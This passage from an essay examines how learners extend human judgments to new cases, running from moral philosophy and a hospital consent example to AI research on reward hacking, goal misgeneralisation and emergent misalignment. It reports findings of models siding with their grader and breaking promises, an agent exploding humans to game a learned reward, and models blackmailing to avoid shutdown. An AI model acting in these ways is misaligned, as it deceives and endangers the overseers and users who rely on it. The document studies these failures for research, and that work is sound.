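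He also quotes a 1978 essay in which David Wiggins and Williams argue that ethics has no hidden level of reality like the one physics and chemistry explore. They conclude that it makes little sense to look for the "simplest theory" of our moral judgments. If they are right, the preference for short rules is less justified in ethics than in physics. The guarantee from learning theory holds only if one of the rules the learner considers is correct, and perhaps no short rule is correct.

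Queloz sometimes overstates the contrast between ethics and science. "The sister's health is a reason to tell her" and "privacy is a reason not to" do not contradict each other, any more than the pros and cons of a job offer do. Pluralism takes away a general way to infer the overall verdict from the reasons. If the staff gave priority to health in one family, it does not follow from that alone that they should do so in the next, where the disease may be milder or the patient more afraid.

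Coherence still provides some evidence. If the staff warn one sister and not another, and nobody can point to any difference between the cases, supervenience implies that at least one decision was wrong. Simon Blackburn, whom Blomberg quotes, says we need not require everything we approve of to be of one kind, but it should worry us if we react differently to two cases and cannot say how they differ. A learner could use this test to find verdicts that people should reconsider. The learner would usually need further judgments from people to settle cases where values conflict, and some of those cases may have no settled answer.

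### Learning the practice from within

McDowell's outsider sees what people do and hears which acts they praise, but does not try to understand them. A language model instead learns from what members of the community have written. They call acts cruel, but they also explain why, make excuses, complain, apologise and argue about borderline cases. To predict such writing well, a model has to learn a good deal about why these acts matter to people.

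This puts the model closer to an observer Williams described, who understands the point of a community's values without adopting them. Blomberg remarks that nobody has clearly explained how understanding the point differs from sharing the values. McDowell includes feelings and a sense of humour in what competent speakers share. If those are necessary, a model without them should make mistakes where little has been written and a person would have to rely on feeling.

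Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, argued in 1998 that neural networks might be able to master a shapeless concept. If a network did, Jackson, Pettit and Smith could reply that it had found a pattern, since it is a finite device that produces verdicts from descriptions. McDowell could reply that it succeeded only because it had learned from people who already understood the concept. Both replies could be right, because a pattern might exist but be too long for anyone to find without that help.

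A model that learns a community's practice from within also depends on how people describe things to it. The sentence "The doctor punished the child with a needle" already implies most of the verdict, and the same model might do much worse with a bare record of movements and sounds. If the community uses a word such as "impure" to keep some people out of its temples, a model that has learned the practice perfectly will extend that use to new cases.

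Researchers could test McDowell's claim with a thick term from a small community whose writing is absent from the model's training data. They could give one copy of the model 200 acts described in plain factual language, each with the community's verdict, and give another copy the same material along with the members' explanations of why they care. If only the copy with the explanations predicted the community's verdicts on unfamiliar acts well, that would support McDowell. If both did, that would not refute him, because even the copy without the explanations would have been trained on a great deal of writing about what people in other communities care about.

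## What a past approval is evidence of

A model could learn the hospital's practice from within, understand why consent matters, and still not act on it. Training might have attached its behaviour to something else that the approvals indicate. An approval is evidence about at least three things that a learner could extend to new requests:

- The actual verdict is what the staff would in fact say about a request if they reviewed it.
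- The underlying feature is what the staff were responding to in the earlier requests, such as the patient's consent.
- The reflective verdict is what the staff would say if they knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through.

All three fit the 1,000 judged requests, because nobody had fooled the staff and they have had no reason to change their minds.

### A forged form that fools the reviewer

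Suppose a man forges his ex-wife's signature to get her medical records, and the forgery is so good that the reviewer approves the request. Only a learner that extends the reviewer's actual verdicts to new cases will disclose records to the next equally skilled forger.

A different forgery is needed to separate consent from the reflective verdict. Suppose a surgeon at another hospital urgently needs an unconscious patient's list of drug allergies. The patient's daughter believes the staff won't release it without a signed consent form, so she signs one in his name. He has not consented, but staff who knew the whole story would send the surgeon the list.

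| Request | Actual verdict | Verdict based on consent | Reflective verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-husband, convincing forgery | disclose | refuse | refuse |
| Daughter, clumsy forgery | refuse | refuse | disclose |
| Daughter, convincing forgery | disclose | refuse | disclose |

When the daughter's forgery is convincing, the reviewer reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. Because the record contains only the approval, a learner may take it as one more reason to trust forms.

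It's unclear which of the three a learner should extend. Actual verdicts include the staff's mistakes. The feature people respond to may be one they ought to ignore, as when the judges in *People v. Hall* responded to race. Reflective verdicts could correct both faults, but nobody has recorded them. The hospital could investigate a sample of old requests, note which verdicts the staff would now change, and have the learner apply similar corrections elsewhere. That would help with forgeries that an investigation can expose, but the learner would still be projecting from checked cases to unchecked ones.

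### Two kinds of generalisation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, drew a related distinction in a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization". A system that learns to label videos from human labels could model the person doing the labeling and predict which label they would choose. Or it could work out what the video shows, in roughly the way the person does, and choose a label on that basis.

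A system that predicts a person's labels and a system that looks for apples both give the label "apple" to an ordinary video of an apple. But suppose a video contains only a written message offering the viewer $100 to label it "apple". The system that predicts the person's label may answer "apple", because the person may take the bribe, but the system that looks for apples will not find one.

Christiano expected that a search for short computer programs would tend to find one that reasons about the person, while a search for small circuits would tend to find one that reasons as the person does. Presumably this is because a short program may be enough to describe a simulation of a whole person, but running it takes far more computation than a small circuit can do. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour either method, depending on whether simplicity means a short program or little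 computation.

An assistant that reasons like the reviewer examines the signature, while one that reasons about her tries to predict whether she will notice a forgery. The first assistant may miss the same forgeries she does, but it won't favour a request because she is likely to be fooled.

### Why human errors favour predicting the rater

In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The rule that best fits their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, which is a reason to expect learners to predict the rater.

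Suppose the hospital's next 1,000 verdicts include 12 approvals of convincing forgeries, which the assistant can detect from the scanned signatures. The consent rule gets those 12 wrong. A learner that keeps the consent rule and treats the 12 as random slips needs about 94 bits to account for them. The rule "disclose if the patient consented or if the reviewer would be fooled" gets all 1,000 right. The description-length test favors this second rule if its extra clause takes fewer than about 94 bits to state.

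Random errors would not have this effect. If the 12 wrong verdicts had nothing in common, the learner would have to list them one by one, which takes about 91 bits and saves almost nothing. Neural networks can learn despite many random errors. In 2017 David Rolnick and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one, and the networks still classified over 90% of new digits correctly. The correct label was still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. When errors are consistent, the wrong label may be the most common one for cases of that type.

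An experiment from the same year shows how training can exploit an error in people's judgments. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people compare short video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping because people could not judge depth in the flat picture. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to see.

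By trial and error, the robot found a position that its raters approved of, and training reinforced it. The experiment therefore shows that training can reward the appearance of success. The robot did not need a model of its raters to find that position, so the result is not evidence that it had learned to reason about them.

### Whether small errors matter

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue between Wentworth and the researcher Eli Tyre, Tyre asks why it would be catastrophic for a reward model to be slightly wrong in a predictable direction. People would lose something where it was wrong, but it might serve them well enough elsewhere. If they knew the errors, they could also correct them, as the robot's designers did.

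Wentworth agrees that an approximation is good enough, provided that it is roughly right everywhere. We can make this exact. Let v(x) be the true value of an action x and r(x) its score, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the action with the highest score and b the action that is really best. Then:

v(a) ≥ r(a) − ε ≥ r(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε

If every score is within ε of the answer's true value, a system that picks the highest-scoring answer loses at most 2ε. This guarantee doesn't hold if the errors are small on average but large in a few places. Suppose ten of a million possible answers are worthless, but raters mistakenly give them the highest scores. Someone who picks answers at random will pick one of the ten about once in 100,000 tries, while a system that picks the highest score will pick one every time.

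Engineers can limit the damage by penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI varied this penalty while training models to summarise text. People liked the summaries better after some training against the reward model but liked them less after more, even though the reward model's scores kept rising.

Tyre suggests that a huge number of examples, perhaps a trillion descriptions of happy and unhappy people, might specify a concept in every respect that matters. Wentworth replies that a capable system will probably acquire a human-like concept of happiness even without labelled examples. But he expects training on ratings to make the system pursue high ratings, because wherever happiness and ratings differ in training, the ratings determine the reward. More examples of the same kind would not change this, since they come with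 ratings too.

This is a serious problem for the usual remedy for proxy rules. To separate forms from consent, the staff can judge a request that has one without the other. They cannot separate consent from their own verdicts in this way, because a perfect prediction of their verdict would, by definition, match whatever they decide about the test case. They can only make their verdicts better informed, so that a learner has fewer errors to copy.

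Tyre also suggests that a learner might generalise only part of the way. After training that penalises stabbing and shooting people, it might learn to avoid harming people in general, without also learning to avoid whatever raters penalise. Avoiding harm may be easier to learn early in training, before the learner knows much about the rating process. Experiments are needed to find out whether this would last through later training.

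### Which side later training favours

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a change during the training of a real model. The researchers compared what the model does for its users and developers with what it does for its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves the same way as one that follows the grader, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

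They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other version, the preferences are the other way round. They trained one copy of the model on each version and gave both copies the same programming tasks. Let R₁ be how often the model uses single quotation marks when it believes the grader prefers them, and R₂ how often it does so when it believes the leadership prefers them. In its simplest form, the measure is:

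gap = R₁ − R₂

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Neither style is better, so code quality does not explain the gap. The documents had to give two authorities opposing preferences because, in early tests, a model that learned only about one authority's taste tended to treat the others as sharing it. If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

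They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It identified the right authority in most comparisons. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, so the later stages had not simply become more responsive to any authority the documents described. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

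Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
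|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was mostly honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and mostly dishonest when it believed the grader did not. It behaved similarly in a task where it could falsify a report. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one feature of coding style, this version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

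This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can shift a model from doing what its developers intend towards doing what it predicts its grader will reward. It does not show how far the released o3 does this, since these stages had no safety training. The grader was also a program, not a person whom the model might fool. But a model that follows its grader over its developers' intent is extending predicted verdicts to new cases, and it will try to satisfy the grader even where the grader is known to be wrong.

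### Instructions as evidence of what people value

In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions don't cover. The document's foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, and its other four values are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

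An instruction is ordinarily the clearest evidence of what someone values, but under this policy it is only evidence of those values. A model is still not free to act on its own theory of what people would want on reflection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports an order of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

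In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The hospital's 1,000 verdicts have the same weakness. If the letter of an instruction, its purpose and the user's welfare all support the same answer, the example cannot show a model which of them to follow when they conflict.

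### Whether past use settles a new case

The case of the forged form has a definite answer on each of the three readings, even if the learner cannot find that answer. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt by asking whether anything in our past use of a word settles how it applies to a new case.

Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, "quus":

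x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and otherwise 5

All their past answers fit both functions. According to the sceptic, to keep using the word as they always have, they should answer 5. They might reply that they were following a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But they have also applied "count" to only a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can suggest that they meant "quount", which gives 5 whenever one of the original heaps had 57 marbles or more.

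Kripke's puzzle resembles grue but is about meaning instead of prediction. With grue, we know what "green" and "grue" mean, and we can eventually look at the next emerald to see which is true of it. But no future observation can show what someone meant by "plus" last year. In the hospital, Goodman's question is whether correct verdicts will keep following consent, while Kripke's is what makes it true that the staff meant "consent" and not "gronsent" all along. If nothing does, there is no fact about what they meant for a learner to recover.

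Kripke rejects the natural answer that people mean addition because they are disposed to give the sum, since they are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit is still adding, only badly. If they meant whatever they were disposed to say, they could never be wrong. In the same way, the staff can mean "consent" and still approve a forgery.

If we count only what people would say under ideal conditions, we have to specify those conditions without assuming that people meant addition. We can't define them as "conditions in which they get the sum right", because that already assumes they meant addition. The reflective verdict has the same problem. If we count reflection as good only when it ends in the right verdict, we need to know the right verdict already.

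Dorst (2014) argues in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that entrenchment does not help, although "plus" has a long record of use and "quus" has none. Goodman's own reasoning, Dorst argues, leads into Kripke's puzzle. For Goodman, a record of use belongs to the class of things a word picks out. To know that green things have a better record than grue things, we must know that people were using "green" for the green ones, but everything they have called green so far was also grue.

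Goodman also cannot appeal to the fact that human minds work alike, because he had argued that a shared disposition to pick out green things would need some feature that sets them apart, and that no such feature exists. Dorst concludes that the problem of grue is a special case of Kripke's, though he leaves open whether we should accept this or reject one of the assumptions behind it.

If detecting grue requires an internal clock or an extra measurement, then green differs from grue in ways that do not depend on anyone's vocabulary. These differences make it more plausible that people's minds and eyes respond to green than to grue.

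In Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, we accept that someone means addition if their answers generally agree with those of the community. This works well for sums, because even people who have never met agree about them. It helps much less with a novel moral case, where people may disagree or may not yet have given any verdict.

### When the old concept has several heirs

Changes in the world can leave even ordinary concepts without a clear application. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong co-wrote, says that most concepts rest on a collection of features that usually occur together, and that a concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. The old definition of death, which relied on the heartbeat, splintered in this way, and a police robot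 still using it would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Concept extrapolation is the paper's term for extending a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Armstrong points out that an old concept may have one natural successor or several. Physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept is clearly continuous with the old one. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, a quantity in physics and how warm something feels.

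The rule requiring a patient's consent to disclose medical information can similarly be extended in more than one way. In March 2013, researchers in Germany published the genome of HeLa cells, which laboratories around the world use. The cells came from Henrietta Lacks, who died of cancer in 1951. Her descendants objected because the genome also revealed information about them. For most older medical records, the person who supplied the information was also the main person it described, so there was no need to specify which of the two had to consent. Because a genome also describes relatives, the rule could now require consent only from the person who supplied the cells, or from the relatives as well.

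Armstrong wants a system to detect such a split and produce several candidate extensions for people to choose between. One of his examples uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". If the system is later given an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it, it should keep both a rule about faces and a rule about words as candidates. He has also tried the approach in a video game. Pictures without labels can help by showing which features vary independently. If the left and right halves of faces never do, the system does not need a separate rule for each half.

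Armstrong concedes that the rule "produce whatever earns the label" always fits the training data best, because it fits perfectly. But he believes that the intended rule ranks close behind for a system with a good model of the world, because real human happiness explains the labels far more simply than stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons would. A system that could identify and exclude the rules about labels might therefore find the intended one next. He says he has not proved this, and the assumption is optimistic for cases like the genome, where both remaining candidates could plausibly be the intended rule.

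He also denies that human values have a true essence that one could find by extrapolating. He concludes that success is possible in principle but not guaranteed. His example of success is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went well beyond what the declaration's authors intended.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith regards this work as philosophy. He is a philosopher at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Philosophers often extend a concept to strange cases by seeking reflective equilibrium, as Goodman and Rawls recommended. AI systems will face decisions that people cannot understand or have no time to review, so they will sometimes have to extend human concepts themselves.

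He calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend our concepts to new cases. People may disagree about using pigs in medical experiments because they have different values, or because they started from the same values and refined them differently. We may still want an AI system to refine our concepts as we would, even if we cannot describe how we do it.

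Carlsmith separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. Like Wentworth, he expects a very capable system to have the knowledge, and thinks the harder problem is getting it to act on that knowledge. Ethics may be especially hard to train because, unlike in forecasting, no later observation shows who was right.

His main example is manipulation. Lying to someone or brainwashing them is clearly wrong, but people have no settled view about much emotional rhetoric, and a system that can predict exactly how a listener will respond faces choices that no human speaker has faced. The system cannot always ask people for their view, because it may foresee that they will give opposite answers depending on how it describes the situation. In choosing a description, it would already be choosing how to influence them. The same problem affects the reflective verdict, which may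 depend on the order in which people learn the facts and on who explains them.

He does not think every extension has to be right. Most of the dangerous behaviour he worries about, such as a system killing people or lying about its motives, is easy to condemn without subtle philosophy. In borderline cases the stakes are often lower, and the system can often ask. Its concept of honesty also only has to withstand the pressure the system puts on it, which is much less if the system treats honesty as a limit on its conduct than if it tries to be as honest as possible.

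Human philosophers extend the same concepts in different ways, so "human-like" does not describe a single method. Carlsmith compares this to the question of whose values an AI system should follow, and does not try to resolve either issue. In the genome case, the outcome could depend on whose extension is used, since researchers and relatives might each endorse the one that suits them even after careful reflection.

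### Discovering a verdict or making one

Legal philosophers have long argued about whether a judge in a hard case finds the answer or creates it. H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but past use of the word "vehicle" may not settle whether it covers roller skates. Hart thought that in such cases the judge has to make a choice that existing law does not dictate. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which the judge should find by working out which principles best fit and justify earlier decisions.

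If Dworkin is right about the genome, a value learner could in principle work out the answer from the reasons for requiring consent at all. If Hart is right, those reasons rule out some policies, such as selling the genome to insurers, but do not determine which of the remaining ones is correct. In August 2013 the US National Institutes of Health and the Lacks family agreed that researchers could apply to use the data and that a group including family members would review the applications. On Hart's view, even a perfect learner in 2012 might have predicted that agreement but could not have known it was correct, because nothing yet made it correct.

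The philosopher Ruth Chang gives another reason why a verdict may not exist in advance. In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose the staff cannot say whether it is better to warn the patient's sister about an inherited disease or to keep the patient's secret. If the two options were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as having a counsellor break the news instead of sending a letter, would make it the better choice. But the staff may agree that a counsellor would be better than a letter and still find it just as hard to choose between warning the sister and keeping the secret.

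A reward model cannot represent two options as being on a par, because it gives each option a single number. Two numbers are either equal or one is higher, and if they are equal, the slightest improvement to either option breaks the tie. If the staff's verdicts split evenly, the two options get equal scores, whether the options are on a par or the staff lack information.

Chang holds that when options are on a par, people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. She has proposed that AI systems should bring people into such choices instead of settling them by calculation. Some philosophers reply that one option is better and we don't know which. If so, more facts or more thought might still reveal it. Commitment is also easier to accept when someone chooses their own career than when a hospital chooses between two sisters, neither of whom made the commitment.

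A system that acts before people have decided can also take the decision away from them. Suppose that in 2012 an assistant had correctly forecast that people would let researchers use the HeLa genome, and had put the genome on a public website. The family and the institutes could still have agreed in 2013 to review each application, but anyone who wanted the data would already have had a copy.

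## What trained models extend from human feedback

A trained model will give a verdict on a new case even when people have not settled which verdict is right. To learn which rule the model follows, experimenters construct cases in which rules that agreed throughout training give different answers. The clearest results come from video games, where the candidate rules are as simple as "go right" and "go to the coin". For language models, it is hard even to list the candidate rules.

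### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

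This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward its designers specified. "Go right" is a proxy rule, like the hospital's form rule. It matched "go to the coin" on every training level and was apparently easier to learn.

This failure is easy to overlook, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies in the agent's path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent made no attempt to seek out the coin, so its small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

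Sometimes the training cases do not show which rule the designers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had extended the colour rather than the shape. In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys that were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

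The experimenters had an induction problem of their own, because an agent's behaviour also fits many rules. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could be heading right or heading for the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues express the inference from behaviour to goal like this:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here τ is the path the agent took, p(τ | R) is the probability of that path if the agent were pursuing goal R, and η(R) is how plausible R was to begin with. If two goals predict the path equally well, only their initial plausibility can separate them, as with green and grue. Further tests favoured "go right" as an account of the agent's movements, but the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned a proxy tied to a location, so a single trained system may contain more than one rule.

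When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably, and a higher percentage helped further. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere in it. But no fixed amount of variety always works. In a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

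### Armstrong's game

Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation aims at systems that notice such ambiguities for themselves. In August 2026 he described a game of his own, "Humans", in which small figures fleeing danger enter the screen from the left. The player must get them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they die. One command makes the rightmost human drill through the obstacle in front. The other makes that human explode, which clears a few blocks but kills everyone nearby. A yellow bar at the top of the screen grows each time a human escapes. After an explosion, a large yellow frowning face appears on the screen to mark the mistake.

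A reward model was trained to infer the aim of a game from recordings of a person playing it well. For each rescue of a human, it received the ten frames before and the ten frames after, with a label marking the rise in reward. It then recognised rescues almost perfectly in recordings it had not seen. But in every recording, a bar on the screen also grew whenever a human was rescued. Armstrong made artificial clips that separated the two, and these showed that the model was responding mostly to the bar. It seldom gave a reward for a rescue when the bar stayed still, and gave one far more often when the bar grew without a rescue.

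This caused no trouble until a second agent began playing to maximize the learned reward. The frowning face, a warning meant to discourage explosions, happened to cover the score bar, and the reward model responded more strongly to this mass of yellow than to any rescue. So the agent learned to press the explosion key as often as it could, blowing up one human after another.

"More yellow appears at the top of the screen" is only a proxy rule for rescues, though the result looks bizarre. It failed because the agent, in searching for high scores, reached frames where more yellow did not mean more rescues.

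Armstrong then used the system to check for its own mistake. It gathered frames from the agent's play that scored high on the learned reward, and trained a classifier to distinguish them from high-reward frames in the human recordings. For comparison, the classifier also had to distinguish levels 0–9 from levels 10–19. Each of the four groups had about 400 images. The classifier separated the agent's frames from the person's during its first pass through the data, but took longer to separate the levels. The agent's high-reward frames thus differed more from the person's than the two groups of levels differed from each other.

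Such a difference is only grounds for suspicion, because the agent might have found a clever new way to save humans. The system retrained the reward model with the suspicious frames added as examples of low reward, though it could have asked a person instead. An agent trained on this corrected reward pressed the drill key all the time, which is close to the best way to play. The classifier could not easily tell this agent's high-reward frames from the human ones.

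The system then had two candidate rewards and no proof of which was right, so Armstrong tried several ways of combining them. Agents that maximised the lower of the two rewards, either moment by moment or over a whole game, saved the humans in almost every case. Averaging the two on a common scale gave erratic results because one rewarded exploding everybody and the other rewarded saving them. A mix that gave the original reward double weight had disastrous results.

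### What edited cases can teach

The corrected agent behaved well, but that does not show that its reward model had learned what a rescue is. A programmer who read about the game reran the experiment to check, and found that the negative examples stopped the explosions without changing the concept the model had learned. The reward model's response to clips in which only the bar moved was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it, and its response to rescues with a frozen bar stayed near zero. The pattern was the same for every number of negative examples the programmer tried, from 0 to the 720 that Armstrong had used.

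The programmer then redrew some frames of real rescues so that the bar stayed still, and labelled them as rewarded. With as few as 40 of these frames, the model began to respond to rescues with a frozen bar. On levels it had not trained on, its response to a bar moving by itself fell from 0.516 to 0.191. This is one person's test of a toy game, and the starting values in the two comparisons differ by 0.06 for no relevant reason, so a rise from 0.578 to 0.597 could be noise. The fall is much too large to be noise.

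Each column of the table is a simple rule for when to give a reward. Comparing the four rules shows why the two kinds of example had such different effects.

| What happens | A human is saved | The bar grows | Both happen | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, bar grows | reward | reward | reward | reward |
| No rescue, bar still | none | none | none | none |
| Rescue, bar frozen | reward | none | none | reward |
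| No rescue, bar grows | none | reward | none | reward |

The game's code moves the bar at every rescue, so unedited play contains only cases from the top two rows, where all four rules agree. The explosions belong in the second row because nobody escapes and the bar doesn't grow, although a yellow face covers it. Labelling the explosions as bad therefore teaches the model to distinguish a growing bar from a yellow face, but these labels fit all four rules equally well.

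A rescue with a frozen bar belongs in the third row. Rewarding it rules out "the bar grows" and "both happen", which no amount of ordinary play could do. It leaves "either happens" possible, and under that rule the model would still have responded fully to a bar moving by itself, so the drop to 0.191 must come from the network's inductive bias. Perhaps once the model had learned to recognise a human leaving the screen, that signal explained the rewards well enough for the model to rely less on the bar. It still relied on the bar somewhat, and adding frames from the fourth row, labelled as unrewarded, might have reduced this further.

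The same reasoning applies when two features almost always occur together, rather than always. If one consent form in 10,000 is a forgery, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of containing no forgeries. The hospital's staff could invent a request with a forged form immediately instead of waiting, possibly for years, for a real one. They can also change only the form and keep the rest of the request the same, whereas a real forgery might come from an unusual address or arrive at night, and the learner could pick up on those differences.

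But someone has to know what to edit and how to label the result. The programmer froze the bar because Armstrong had already identified it as the problem, and labelled those frames as rewarded because the point of the game is to save humans. Armstrong's own procedure compares sets of images without any information about which features matter, so it can detect a problem even when nobody suspects the bar. It can't teach the model what a rescue is, though, because it only has frames from actual play to learn from.

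### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Language models sometimes extend rules that nobody would have thought to test for. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and it sometimes recommended that AI enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with almost none of the original model's. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

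The 6,000 examples fit a narrow rule, "put hidden flaws in code", and a broad one, "harm the people you are dealing with". A model that had learned only the narrow rule would have answered the other questions normally. After training, GPT-4o sometimes followed the broad rule, but most of its answers were still acceptable. The share of unacceptable answers also depended on the choice of questions, and was lower on a wider set.

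In a control experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. Training on these examples produced almost no misalignment elsewhere. The model seems to have extended something about the character of whoever would write such a reply, since the same code was evidence of malice in the original experiment but of helpfulness in the control.

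Later in 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied why models tend to learn the broad rule. Models they trained on bad medical advice became harmful on other subjects too. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training favoured general harmfulness, which fitted the examples more efficiently. The rule that was simpler for the network was, in this case, much worse than the complicated one.

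The broad rule is not gerrymandered. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage their customers' software are often untrustworthy in other ways, so a reader who knew only about the code might reasonably expect more bad behaviour. The model generalized in a similar way, but to its own conduct.

### Training on reasons and training on the test

If bad conduct can spread from a narrow set of examples, good conduct might spread too. Anthropic had reason to test this, because in 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried various ways of correcting this in Anthropic's older Claude models. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three types of dilemma, which gave it an incentive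 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

They first trained the model on roughly 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, with the assistant resisting the temptation in every one. This helped surprisingly little. Training helped far more when the assistant also discussed its values and explained why it was declining. Finally, they tried conversations in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the temptation is the user's. The table gives amounts in tokens, the words and parts of words that models process.

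| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, temptation resisted | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as many tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct, whereas training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in situations unlike the test. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on test-like dilemmas, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Opus 4.5 came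 later and had a different mix of training.

We can understand these results by asking which rules are consistent with each kind of material. A transcript in which an assistant declines to blackmail an engineer fits "don't harm people to protect yourself", but also "don't use personal secrets you find in emails" and "don't do anything dramatic". An explanation shows the model which features of the case mattered, so it partly serves the same purpose as an edited case, separating considerations that the action alone does not.

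McDowell claims that an outsider who sees only which acts a community praises, and not the point of praising them, will misjudge unusual cases. Adding reasons to the replies to the same sort of dilemma reduced misbehaviour from 15% to about 3%, which fits this claim. But it is not a clean test, because Claude was hardly an outsider to begin with, and the replies with reasons may have been better in other respects. The quality of the replies also mattered a great deal. When preparing the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. When they left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

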